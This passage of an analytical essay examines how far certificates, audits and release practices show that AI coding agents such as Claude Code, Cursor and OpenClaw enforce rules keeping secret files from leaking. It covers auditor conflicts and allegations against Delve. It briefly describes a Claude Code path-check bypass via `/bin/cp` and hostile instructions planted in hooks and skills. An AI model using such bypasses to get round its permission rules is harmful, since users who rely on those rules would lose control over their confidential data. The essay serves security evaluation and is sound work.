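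However, the testing requirements, as published, set no maximum failure rate. Suppose one agent leaks no secrets in 3,000 scenarios, while another leaks one in 60 of them (2 per cent) and its maker assigns an engineer and a deadline to every failure. Both makers could have met the requirement to test and follow up. AIUC reviews the results before it issues a certificate and may well apply its own limit, but a buyer would need to see that limit to know what "passed" means.

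### Secret files under AIUC-1

Judging by its title, requirement A004, "Protect IP & trade secrets", is the closest to the secret-files promise. It calls for safeguards or technical controls against leaks of confidential information, but the only measure a company "should" take is to give users guidance, such as telling employees not to enter trade secrets. Companies "may" also use software that detects proprietary information in outputs or choose a model provider that does not retain data. Such guidance does little to prevent leaks by a coding agent, which can open a confidential file without anyone entering its contents.

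The newer requirement, A008, is stricter but narrower. A company should detect credentials, such as passwords for online services, in what users enter, keep them out of generated code and store them securely. AIUC suggests detecting them by their typical patterns or by how random they look. These methods would catch many access keys but miss a confidential merger plan, because it looks like any other document.

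Other requirements limit what the agent can do. Under A003, a company should restrict the agent to data relevant to its task. Under B006, it should restrict the agent to authorised actions, for instance by letting it contact only approved services, and should monitor attempts to go further. Under D003, it should restrict tool calls to approved functions and check their parameters before they run. These controls are sensible, but a company could meet D003 and still let through a shell command that runs a script that reads a secret file.

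B006 lists stronger protections that a company "may" adopt. These include running the agent in a sandbox that limits access to files, the network and credentials; checking every tool call against a written policy before it runs; watching for changes to tool connectors after approval; and scanning hooks and skills for hostile instructions. Lovable correctly lists sandboxed execution among the subjects the standard covers, but a buyer cannot infer from the certificate alone that a certified agent has a sandbox.

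None of the 51 requirements covers whether the installed package matches its source. Code signing is an optional control under E004, the requirement on approving changes, and signing did not stop the October attack on LiteLLM.

Requirement B010 covers the code that a coding agent writes for its user. A company should steer the agent away from common web vulnerabilities, home-made cryptography and package references that accept any version, and should check that suggested packages exist. These measures can protect people who run the generated code, but they provide no evidence that the framework's own permission checks are sound.

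One requirement, B003, may make outside checking harder. Under it, a company should limit public disclosure of details such as algorithms, system configurations and performance figures, because attackers could use them. Outsiders need some of the same details to audit a framework or interpret a test result. AIUC allows disclosure after internal approval, so an open-source maker could probably comply, but a maker that would rather not publish test results could cite B003 as its reason.

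### Whether an auditor reads the code

Sensiba says that AIUC-1 requires an accredited auditor to review production code, configuration and logs. If so, AIUC-1 goes further than an ordinary SOC 2 examination. BSI describes its audit in terms of governance and controls and does not mention code. The difference may just be emphasis, since an auditor can read a few pieces of code to confirm that a control exists.

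Ada Logics and Trail of Bits search code for flaws, whereas an AIUC-1 auditor may read it only to confirm that a control exists. If a maker claims that its framework checks every file path against the deny rules, the auditor might only ask to see the function that does this and a log of it blocking a request. Certification takes four to eight weeks, including the time to close gaps and run tests, which leaves little time to search a large framework thoroughly. Unless the audit report describes a search for flaws and names the commit, a buyer should assume that nobody searched for them.

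### Cursor's certificate

Cursor, a widely used coding agent, announced its AIUC-1 certificate in August 2026. Moras argues in *Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification for agent security and reliability* that customers can learn a lot from existing certificates about how a company protects data, but less about how its agent behaves. Cursor already had a SOC 2 Type II report and was working towards ISO 27001 and ISO 42001.

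Schellman, the auditor, reviewed Cursor's documented controls and, in Moras's words, validated the "AI governance practices and implementations behind them". Separately, evaluators put the agents through several thousand scenarios in two rounds, including requests to write insecure code, run unsafe commands and delete data. Moras does not name the evaluators, but under the scheme they usually come from AIUC.

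The tests covered Cursor's "key agent surfaces", including its code editor and cloud agents, in a "representative enterprise configuration". Cursor's safeguards there include rules, hooks and Auto-review, which evaluates risky commands before they run. Moras reports that Cursor passed and that its safeguards held in ordinary and hostile conditions.

This is useful evidence because people outside Cursor attacked the finished product with its safeguards in place. That is more than a SOC 2 report normally provides. A buyer can reasonably infer that Cursor handles a broad range of known attacks well in a setup like the one tested.

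The secret-files promise is more demanding, and the public announcement supports each of its five conditions to a different degree:

| Condition | Support from the certificate | What a buyer still needs |
|---|---|---|
| The rule says what the user means | Little, because the testers used a representative configuration | A test of the buyer's own rules |
| The code enforces it on every action | Some, from the audit and several thousand scenarios | Evidence about the routes that no scenario used |
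| The package was built from that code | Almost none | A provenance record or an independent rebuild |
| That package and configuration are running | Almost none | A check of the buyer's own machines |
| The evidence fits the current version | Some, if the last test was recent | The version tested and the changes since |

A customer's protection depends heavily on configuration. Customers can write their own rules and hooks, so a firm that has written none may have less protection than the product the evaluators tested. A freelancer's personal subscription may differ even more from an enterprise setup. The phrase "key agent surfaces" also leaves unclear which forms of Cursor were tested, so buyers should check whether the one they use was included.

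Moras explains that the evaluators also tested Cursor's controls together with the model's own safeguards. If an agent does not upload a secret file, the scenario counts in its favour whether a rule blocked the upload or the model declined to attempt it. A combined score reflects the outcome, which is what matters to most customers, but it cannot show how well the rules would work if an attacker had fooled the model. Evaluators could measure this by using a model that attempts every harmful action and counting how many the framework blocks.

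By the rule of three, even zero failures in 3,000 independent scenarios would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.1 per cent on similar ones.

AIUC makes much the same point about certificates in general. It urged the Financial Stability Board to tell banks that a provider's certificates "do not by themselves demonstrate" that a particular use is properly configured and controlled. AIUC presumably had broader company certificates mainly in mind, since its own standard covers specific agents. But the argument also applies to Cursor, because thousands of firms use it with different rules, connectors and permissions. Each firm can learn something about the product from a certificate for a typical setup, but much less about its own installation.

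Cursor makes the full report available through its trust portal. That report includes the scope and detailed results, and may contain some of the missing details. AIUC suggests that an assurance record should identify the configuration, the version of the criteria, the date and scope of testing, any open findings and the changes that would require a new assessment. A buyer could check Cursor's report for these items and for the pass mark, the optional controls Cursor chose and any scenarios it failed in the first round.

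### The AICPA offering and the STAR Registry

In October 2026 the AICPA, the American accountants' body behind SOC 2, announced a joint offering with AIUC. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1 for AI agents. Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents.

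Combining SOC 2 with AIUC-1 makes sense because each covers something the other largely leaves out. SOC 2 deals with how a company runs its service, and AIUC-1 adds tests of the agent. But "comprehensive" is a strong word for the combination, because AIUC-1 doesn't require comparing a package with its source, and a SOC 2 accountant examines only the systems and controls within the agreed scope. The two scopes may also differ. SOC 2 might cover a company's cloud service over the past year, while AIUC-1 covers a desktop agent tested last month. A buyer should check that both include the product before treating them as one body of evidence.

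The joint offering may also lead buyers to trust AIUC-1 sooner, because they already know SOC 2. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who has written about compliance certificates for years, observes that a new certificate's standing settles over several cycles, as auditors compete and buyers learn what to ask. Zeltser thinks AIUC-1 is at the start of that process.

Buyers can also look for the certificate in a public registry. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that contributed to AIUC-1, runs the STAR Registry, where providers of cloud and AI services document their security controls. Since June, companies listed there that hold an AIUC-1 certificate have been able to add a mark to their entry. The Alliance says this will help buyers identify providers with safe, secure and reliable agents.

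Checking a registry is more convenient than searching vendors' websites. But the mark appears on a company's entry, even though the certificate covers particular agents. If a company sells five agents and has certified one, a hurried buyer could assume that the mark applies to all of them. A missing mark is weak evidence that a company has no certificate, because a certified company may not be in the registry.

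### Legal duties and public standards

A private certificate does not establish that a product complies with the law. Under E012, a company must document which AI laws and standards apply to it, what data protections they require and how it plans to comply. An auditor can confirm that the documents exist and look reasonable, but only regulators and courts can decide whether the company has understood its duties correctly. Sensiba says AIUC-1 puts the European Union's AI Act and other frameworks into practice. AIUC is more cautious in its advice to banks, and says the standard does not replace a firm's legal obligations.

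AIUC was responding to a draft set of sound practices that the Financial Stability Board proposed in June 2026 for banks and other financial firms that adopt AI. By AIUC's account, the draft discusses certificates alongside audit rights and pooled audits, in which several customers share the cost and results of one examination. It also acknowledges that existing assurance tools may not show how to integrate an agent safely into a firm's own systems.

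Pooled audits could suit agent frameworks particularly well. A single bank may have too little influence to get access to a closed framework's source code, and commissioning an audit alone would be expensive. Twenty banks that use the same framework could negotiate access together, choose the auditor themselves and agree on a scope that includes the permission code and connectors. Each bank would still have to test its own settings.

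In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has an AI Agent Standards Initiative (page updated April 2026). NIST describes agents as programs that interact with their environment and take self-directed actions towards a goal someone else has set. AIUC-1 already draws on NIST's work, including its framework for managing AI risk and its classification of attacks on AI systems, but an AIUC-1 certificate is not a NIST approval.

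AIUC proposes separating the agent from the "agentic system" around it, which includes the prompts, tools, permissions, memory and human oversight. This distinction can affect what a future standard covers. If a standard covered only the agent, a tester could examine how the model behaves and leave out the framework that is supposed to constrain it. The wider definition would cover the framework and its settings, though a standard would still have to specify how thoroughly testers must examine them.

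## Who checks the auditors and certifiers

A buyer can learn from a certificate's scope what the assessor agreed to examine, but usually cannot tell whether the assessor did the work well or reported the results honestly.

### What makes an opinion worth having

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how attackers work, from assurance professionals, who know how to check controls and records. Neither background qualifies someone to assess everything, because an accountant may never think of attacking a permission check and a penetration tester might not know how to check a year of release approvals.

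The assessor also needs enough access to test the claim. Someone who reads only policy documents cannot tell whether the code follows them, and an assessment with a narrow scope can miss a serious flaw even if everyone involved is honest.

Freedom to publish bad findings matters more than it may seem. Suppose a framework has a serious flaw, and each competent tester has a 30 per cent chance of missing it. If the maker hires four testers separately and can suppress their reports, the chance of getting at least one clean report is

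1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76 per cent

The maker publishes only the clean report, and readers assume the test had just a 30 per cent chance of missing the flaw. If makers had to announce each test before it began, readers could ask what happened to the other reports.

Finally, the assessor should have no stake in the result, which is hard to arrange because payment is not the only kind of stake. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman argues that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that it lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In one invented example, the company under evaluation offers the evaluator a job at four times their salary, and the evaluator also worries that a critical report would mean no invitation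 to the next evaluation. The worry about invitations applies to any closed framework, since its maker controls access to the code and can stop inviting a harsh critic.

### Accreditation and payment

For ISO standards, an accreditation body checks whether the certification bodies that audit companies are competent and impartial. SOC 2 reports come from licensed accountants instead. Other accountants review the accounting firms in the AICPA's programme once every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). Lema AI's *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms*, a vendor's blog post, points out that a new firm can sell reports before anyone has reviewed its work.

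AIUC itself accredits the auditors for AIUC-1, with no outside accreditor, as Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. When Zeltser wrote, the standard also didn't define "AI agent", so the vendor could decide what counted as one and which agent to certify.

Even good accreditation checks only an assessor's procedures and a sample of past work. It cannot remove the assessor's incentive to please the company that chooses and pays it. An assessor that often gives failing results may lose customers to a more lenient rival. Zeltser observes that audit firms compete for repeat business, and that promises of "fast and easy" reports have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports.

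Someone other than the company being assessed could choose and pay the assessor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to handle accreditation and funding, because AI safety claims now rest on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. If such a body collected the fees and assigned the assessors, an assessor would not lose its next job over a harsh report. OSTIF's support for the Ada Logics audits had a similar effect on a small scale, since the 25 projects did not choose their auditor.

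### The allegations against Delve

Delve is a start-up whose software helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits. In March 2026 an anonymous writer who claimed to work for one of its customers accused it of fabricating evidence (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). The software allegedly supplied minutes of board meetings that never took place, three invented security incidents and the same ten business risks for every customer, all of which customers could accept with a few clicks. DeepDelver also alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions in advance and that audit firms approved them without real checks. DeepDelver estimated that over 99 per cent of Delve's customers in the previous six months had used one of two audit firms.

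DeepDelver also says that the price fell from $15,000 to $6,000 during the sale, and that the lower price included ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the test, it would have paid only $30 an hour. The writer's company then adopted security policies that it knew were inaccurate, because it had no time to rewrite them. If this account is true, the customer was partly responsible too. A company that mainly wants a certificate to close a sale of its own has little reason to complain about an easy audit.

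Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims*, published on 20 March, denied the allegations. Delve said that its software gathers information and that independent, licensed auditors, not Delve, test the controls and issue the final reports. It said customers can bring their own auditor or choose one from its network. It described the board minutes as templates for customers to edit, and said that reports naturally resemble one another when companies adopt standard controls.

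The two accounts overlap more than their tone suggests. Delve itself says the customer receives a draft report before the auditors test the controls. This could be harmless, because a SOC 2 report includes the company's description of its own system, which someone can write early. But if the draft already contained the auditor's conclusions, as DeepDelver alleges, that would be a serious breach. The auditors' working papers could probably settle the question by showing who ran each test and when.

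Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, later said that an attacker had bought the product under false pretences, taken internal data and used it in a smear campaign. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, he said that the anonymous posts mixed fabricated claims with material taken out of context. Even if the theft happened as he described, the stolen documents could be genuine, so it would not settle whether the allegations were true. Kaushik also apologised to customers and admitted that Delve had fallen short of its own standards as it grew. Delve removed some audit firms from its network and stopped all automation that interacted with audit work. These changes suggest that DeepDelver's complaints about the auditors had some basis, though they do not amount to an admission of fraud.

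No court, regulator or professional body seems to have ruled publicly on the allegations by early December 2026. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported in April that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator had dropped Delve, but an investor's decision does not establish whether the allegations are true. According to Lema AI, the AICPA promised action against its members if the auditors involved turned out to be unlicensed, outside peer review or in breach of professional standards. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) says hundreds of companies may be relying on unsound reports if the allegations are accurate.

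The AICPA has since tightened its checks on SOC 2 work generally. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that an auditor may use a third-party platform but must still design the work around each client's risks. A firm that produces identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different clients breaches the standards. This partly answers Delve's point about standardisation, because even when companies use the same list of controls, their auditors should produce separate results for each company.

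Peer reviewers who suspect copying may now compare several of a firm's reports, often about five. A reviewer needs at least two copied reports to notice that they match. If a firm copied half its reports, five picked at random would have an 81 per cent chance of including at least two copies, but if it copied a tenth, the chance would be only 8 per cent. This check should therefore catch a firm that copies nearly everything, but could easily miss one that copies reports only for its least demanding clients.

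### LiteLLM's badges

LiteLLM's website advertised SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 certification around the time that attackers published malicious LiteLLM releases on 24 March. TechInformed relays a TechCrunch report that Delve had handled the earlier certification work. On 30 March LiteLLM announced that it would seek both certifications again with help from Vanta, a competitor of Delve. Dholakia wrote in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company was looking for independent auditors. Digital Today, a Korean news site, adds that LiteLLM intended to select its auditor directly.

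Nobody has shown that LiteLLM's reports were fabricated, and the attack does not prove that the badges were false. LiteLLM's decision to replace the reports does not prove it either, because once customers doubted them, the company had good reason to replace them even if they were accurate.

Even an honest SOC 2 report would not have ruled out the attack, which came through a hijacked security scanner. According to TechInformed, LiteLLM blamed the extent of the damage partly on a shared build environment, which a careful auditor might have objected to. SOC 2 also has a criterion on managing suppliers, so an auditor can report that a company manages them badly. But the auditor's opinion covers a past period, and attackers took over the scanner only five days before LiteLLM's malicious releases. Even a recent report would have covered a time when the scanner was still safe.

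False reports and unsafe packages are separate problems that need different remedies. Better oversight of accountants would reduce the number of false reports, but users need evidence about a package itself to learn whether it is safe to install. After the attack, an outside firm, Veria Labs, reviewed LiteLLM's check of its last 20 versions, according to LiteLLM (2026). That review provides much more information about those packages than a certificate about the company does.

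LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* announces that an independent auditor has completed the new examination, but it doesn't name the auditor or give a date. A buyer should look for both in the report and check whether the period it covers includes October, when LiteLLM's own pipeline published another malicious release.

### When the certifier also sells insurance

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser cites another critic, Zack Korman, who argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. The objection applies even if nobody fabricates anything. A stricter standard would leave AIUC with fewer companies to certify, and AIUC could lose both a certification fee and an insurance customer if it made a test harsher. An auditor who questioned AIUC's tests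 would be challenging the company that accredits auditors.

AIUC also helps companies close gaps before it tests them. Desai warns that an evaluator's objectivity "deserves scrutiny" if the same firm helped design the controls. Desai is writing about AI assessments in general and praises AIUC's joint offering with the AICPA in the same article, but the warning applies to AIUC too.

Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings. Bond issuers pay agencies to rate their bonds, and this contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A lenient agency could win business while investors bore most of the losses. AIUC's founders reply that their position is different because an insurer pays when a certified agent causes a loss. Their reply has merit, since a rating agency does not normally have to compensate investors for a bad rating, whereas an insurer that certifies dangerous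 agents should eventually receive expensive claims.

How well this works depends on the kind of harm. The yearly cost to AIUC of one lenient certificate is roughly

cost = q × k × p × v × L

Here q is the chance that the certified company also buys insurance, k is the share of each claim that AIUC pays itself, and p is the extra chance of an incident caused by the lenient test. The chance that an incident leads to a valid claim is v, and L is the size of the claim. In the following table the numbers are invented, and AIUC insures every certified company and pays every claim in full (q = k = 1):

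| Incident | p | v | L | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent issues wrongful refunds | 50% | 90% | $200,000 | $90,000 |
| Agent leaks a secret file | 2% | 10% | $5,000,000 | $10,000 |

Suppose AIUC earns $30,000 from the certificate and the policy. It would lose money if it were lenient about refunds, so it has good reason to test refunds properly. It would still profit if it were lenient about secret files, even though a single leak is 25 times as expensive. Leaks are rarer in this example, and most never become claims because nobody notices them or traces them to the agent.

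The incentive weakens further if only half of certified companies buy insurance and larger insurers bear 80 per cent of each claim. Both costs then fall by 90 per cent, to $9,000 and $1,000, and leniency is profitable in both cases. Young insurance companies often pass much of their risk to larger ones. A buyer who wants to rely on the insurance argument should therefore ask AIUC what share of losses it keeps and how many of its certified customers it insures.

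A flaw in a widely used framework could produce many large, visible claims at once. But a start-up can lose no more than the money it has, so once that is gone, a bigger disaster costs it nothing extra. The larger insurers behind it would bear the remaining losses, so they may have a stronger reason to inspect its tests. They could also protect themselves by excluding data leaks from the policy, which would not make the tests any stricter.

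A public failure would also damage AIUC's reputation. In the Transparency Coalition article *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, Bruce Barcott gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. The threat of ruin is a deterrent, but it did not prevent the Enron fraud, and the main credit-rating agencies survived the 2008 financial crisis.

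The insurance reply is therefore strongest for frequent, easily noticed losses such as wrongful refunds, and much weaker for the secret-files promise. AIUC could strengthen it by publishing how often certified agents lead to claims, compared with uncertified ones. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether AIUC's losses have improved its tests.

### Proposals for frontier AI developers

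Governments have also begun to call for outside assessment, mainly of frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 calls for developers to watch for risks, set up internal safeguards, have outsiders check that the safeguards work, and have an independent board committee oversee the findings. Desai objects that the accord does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality.

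Desai has a commercial interest in this argument because Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, was the first auditor that AIUC accredited, and would probably gain from rules that favoured established firms. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), by another auditor, openly argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones, as well as protecting the public.

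The criticism is still sound, because "independent" means little if each developer can define it. But Desai's remedies, which include minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and outside quality reviews, would let developers choose and pay their assessors. Rules on who chooses assessors would address this conflict of interest more directly, and would be less convenient for audit firms.

*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights non-profit, warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

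CDT also doubts that better rules for assessors would be enough. Its companion article, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, accepts that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest, but describes reliable assessment as an unsolved technical problem. Even an honest, well-paid and independent tester can use a test that measures the wrong thing.

Three American states have gone further than the accord and passed laws. According to Transparency Coalition, Illinois requires frontier developers to have independent audits every year and regulates access to the results and their publication. California is creating a registry of AI auditors and barring anyone outside it from offering or conducting an AI audit, while working groups develop standards. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

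The accord and the Illinois law concern frontier developers and cover agent frameworks only in part. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make both advanced models and coding agents, so an assessor might also examine some framework controls. But an audit of how a company manages catastrophic risk need not cover whether its coding agent obeys a deny rule. Small projects that build frameworks around other companies' models would probably fall outside these schemes. California's registry regulates the auditors, so it could have a wider effect if its definition of an AI audit includes frameworks.

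Britain instead treated assurance as an industry to develop. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) set out government support for independent assurance firms and explored ways to improve the quality of their market. It counted over 524 companies in the wider AI assurance market, worth about £1.01 billion in 2024, and projected growth to more than £18.8 billion by 2035 (about 30 per cent a year) if barriers to AI adoption came down. The government that published the roadmap has since left office, so its plans may no longer reflect British policy.

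## Whether the evidence keeps up with new releases

Even an honest, competent assessor examines only one version of a framework, and the maker may replace that version within days. How long the findings stay useful depends on how often new versions appear and what changes in them.

### Release counts for four frameworks

Claude Code's version numbers give an upper limit on how often it is released. Anthropic (2026) lists 2.1.261 as the last version in the week ending 4 September. Releasebot, a site that collects release notes, first recorded 2.1.335 on 3 December (*Claude Code Updates & Release Notes*, 2026). That is 74 version numbers in 90 days, or one every 1.2 days, though Anthropic may have skipped some. The dates in Anthropic's changelog suggest a slower pace, with seven dated entries for the 12 days from 30 October to 10 November, a rate of just over 50 in 90 days.

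Gemini CLI, which is open source, followed a weekly schedule for a while. Google's *Gemini CLI release notes* (2026) dates version 0.60.0 to 15 September, and Google's *Latest stable release* (2026) dates 0.64.0 to 13 October, so the minor version number rose by four in 28 days. Stable releases then stopped for at least 40 days, with 0.64.0 still the latest on 22 November. This was probably because Google was working on something else, as it had already moved unpaid users to another product, Antigravity CLI, in June. An assessment of 0.64.0 would have stayed current throughout the pause.

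OpenClaw, also open source, numbers its versions by year, month and a counter. According to Releasebot's *OpenClaw Release Notes* (2026), version 2026.11.3 came out on 10 November, which implies at most three stable releases in the first ten days of the month. That version added 34 pull requests (sets of changes that the maintainers had accepted) to the previous one.

Cursor's public posts describe new features rather than individual builds, so they do not give a comparable count. Releasebot's *Cursor Release Notes* (2026) lists seven feature announcements between 23 September and 6 November, counting two posts about the same product as one.

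### How much quarterly testing covers

If a maker releases a version every r days and a tester examines one every T days, then

share of versions tested ≈ r / T

With daily releases and quarterly tests, the share is about 1 in 90. The counts above give these figures for T = 90 days:

| Framework | Dates used | Average gap between versions | Share tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 4 September to 3 December | 1.2 to 1.7 days | 1 in 74 to 1 in 52 |
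| OpenClaw | 1 to 10 November | At least 3.3 days | At least 1 in 27 |
| Gemini CLI | 15 September to 13 October | 7 days | 1 in 13 |

If an assessment takes longer than the time between releases, its report describes an outdated version by the time it appears. An AIUC-1 certification takes four to eight weeks. If the testers choose a version at the start, Claude Code could be 23 to 46 version numbers ahead by the end, and a framework with weekly releases would be four to eight ahead.

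The evidence then ages until the next report. If A is the number of days from choosing a version to publishing the report, the average age of the evidence is

A + T / 2

If the evidence is 42 days old when a report comes out (A = 42) and reports come out every 90 days (T = 90), the evidence is on average 87 days old, or about 72 Claude Code version numbers behind. Just before the next report, it is 132 days old.

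These figures may make the problem look worse than it is, because a new version matters only if it changes something the evidence relied on. Suppose each release has an independent chance p of breaking the secret-files rule. After n releases, the chance that at least one has broken it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Over 74 releases, this is about 7 per cent if p is 0.1 per cent and about 52 per cent if p is 1 per cent. A buyer therefore needs to know how often a maker changes the code that enforces permissions.

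### How often the permission code changes

Six of the seven Claude Code changelog entries from 30 October to 10 November list changes to permissions, hooks or the settings that organisations manage. Many of these changes made the product stricter, so they don't suggest that p is close to six in seven. But even a stricter check can make an earlier report wrong about what the product does.

One change to Claude Code on 9 November made its path checks for `cp` and `mv`, the commands that copy and move files, apply in full when the command's location is written out, as in `/bin/cp`. Until then, the longer form bypassed some of the checks, so a tester who had tried only `cp` in October could have reported that the checks worked.

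On the same day, Anthropic stopped showing permission prompts for tool calls that come from mods, the add-ons that can change how Claude Code behaves. This applies even if the user has an "ask" rule for the action, though deny rules and organisation policy still apply. A user who relied on being asked before a secret file was opened would have lost some protection without editing any rules.

A new release can also remove a protection soon after it was added. Version 2.1.232 changed the permission rules for files redirected into a command with `<`. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.233* records that the next version reversed this change and that a narrower one would follow. Checks on these files apply only from version 2.1.257, released about two or three weeks later. An accurate, favourable test of 2.1.232 could therefore have misled anyone who installed the next version.

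### Changes without a new version

A framework's behaviour can also change while its version number stays the same:

- The maker can change settings from its own servers. Claude Code fetches feature flags, which switch parts of the program on or off remotely. Since November, users have been able to stop this and keep the built-in defaults. For business accounts, settings fetched from Anthropic now apply without an approval prompt.
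- A check may run on the maker's server. Claude Code's auto mode can send proposed actions to one, so the maker could change how it judges them without updating the user's copy.
- The model can change. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.228* describes a rule that lets newer models overwrite an existing file they have not read in the current session, while older models must read it first. Switching models therefore changes what the framework allows, as well as what the agent tries to do.
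- A supplier can withdraw a model. OpenAI planned to cut off Cursor's access to its models on 12 November, then extended it with no end date, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026).
- Skills, mods and remote tool servers can change separately. Claude Code sessions that run without a user interface now reload mods in one project folder whenever their files change.

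Makers can also give different users different configurations at the same time. Cursor's engineers compare versions of the framework through A/B tests, which give groups of users different settings. They have used these tests to decide which tool descriptions the model receives at the start of a conversation. They also cut about 66 per cent of Cursor's system prompt as models improved. An assessor and a customer whose accounts are in different test groups may be using different configurations of the same product.

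An assessment record should therefore include the version, the model, the flags, the fetched settings and the hashes of any skills and mods. If a check runs on the maker's server, the assessor can record little more than the date unless the server supports remote attestation.

### Cursor since its certificate

Cursor received its AIUC-1 certificate in August 2026, the same month SpaceX acquired the company. SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Grok Build kept Cursor's agent framework, while *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026) describes a "rebuilt agent architecture". Both accounts could be true, but it is unclear how much of the code the evaluators tested is still in use. The same framework now powers SpaceX's terminal tool, which was a separate product when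 Cursor earned the certificate.

Some of the new features matter for the promise about secret files. Since October, users have been able to read and direct an agent on their computer from a phone. This is on by default for everyone except Enterprise organisations, and the evaluators tested an Enterprise-type setup. In November, Cursor added a way to build an app and publish it online. It checks for exposed credentials first, but a published app is still a new way for confidential data to get out.

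The next quarterly tests were due around November. A round that finished before the rename may have missed the redesign, and the following one might not come until February. Moras does not mention any rule for suspending the certificate if the product changes substantially or someone publishes a serious flaw between tests. AIUC-1 certificates for coding agents have existed only since July 2026, so there is little record of how AIUC handles such cases.

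In 2024 the French security laboratory NinjaLab disclosed a flaw in Infineon's security chips that had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations under Common Criteria, a long-standing international scheme for certifying product security. Retesting at every release might not have helped, because the evaluators did not know to look for this flaw.

### Older rules on which changes matter

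Common Criteria has a procedure called assurance continuity for products that change after certification. The maker writes an analysis of each change and its effect on security. If the certification body agrees that the effect is minor, it extends the certificate to the new version without a search for newly discovered kinds of attack. If the change is major, a laboratory evaluates the product again and can reuse some of its earlier work.

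FIPS 140 is the American and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt and sign data. FedRAMP approves cloud services for American federal agencies. It used to require approval before each significant change, but in 2025 it introduced rules that rely more on giving notice. The schemes draw their lines differently:

| Scheme | Light treatment | Heavier treatment |
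|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | The certifier reviews the maker's analysis of a minor change | A laboratory re-evaluates a major change |
| FIPS 140 | A laboratory confirms that a change does not affect security | A change to less than 30 per cent of the security features needs a partial retest, and a larger one needs full validation |
| FedRAMP, 2025 rules | Routine changes need no notice, and moderate ones need notice within ten working days afterwards | A major change needs notice at least 30 working days in advance |

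Validation can come long after a release. Version 3.1.2 of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, came out in August 2023, and its cryptographic module received FIPS 140 validation in March 2025, about 19 months later. OpenSSL's developers ended support for the 3.1 series that month. At its recent pace, Claude Code would go through about 475 new version numbers in 19 months.

FIPS 140 has a separate route for fixes to publicly known vulnerabilities. Certifiers of agent frameworks should offer one too, because otherwise a maker that fixes a vulnerability to protect its users may lose its certificate.

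The size of a change is a poor test of whether permission code needs reassessment. The `/bin/cp` fix was probably a tiny part of the product, but it closed a gap that could matter a lot to someone with secret files. A better test is whether a change affects how the framework interprets actions, decides whether to allow them or lets data out. But by that test, most of Claude Code's recent releases would need at least some reassessment, and no scheme that relies on people reading reports could keep up.

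### Staying on an assessed version

An organisation can instead choose not to upgrade. Since June, Anthropic has let administrators require an approved range of Claude Code versions. This keeps the installed code close to what the assessor examined, though server-side changes can still affect how it behaves.

The main risk of staying on an older version is missing security fixes, which often arrive inside ordinary releases. Gemini CLI's 1 September release handled symbolic links, which redirect one file path to another, more consistently. Versions over the next two weeks blocked a way to misuse the login process for tool connectors and strengthened the sandbox. A firm that stayed on the August version would have missed all of these changes. Attackers can read the release notes too and look for firms that have not updated.

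As a compromise, OpenClaw's maintainers offer what they call an extended-stable release. Version 2026.9.37 combines code from the end of September with critical security fixes. With one of these fixes, OpenClaw now applies the rules that forbid the agent from reading certain media files when it prepares attachments. Without that fix, a secret file could have leaked through an attachment.

But this version still contains 28 pull requests, compared with 34 in the ordinary release of the same day, because the maintainers also included reliability fixes and some new features. They published it from a maintenance line they had already retired, so users could not have counted on getting it. A version that received only security fixes for a promised period would be easier to assess, but someone would have to pay for adapting each fix to old code.

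### Reviewing only what changed

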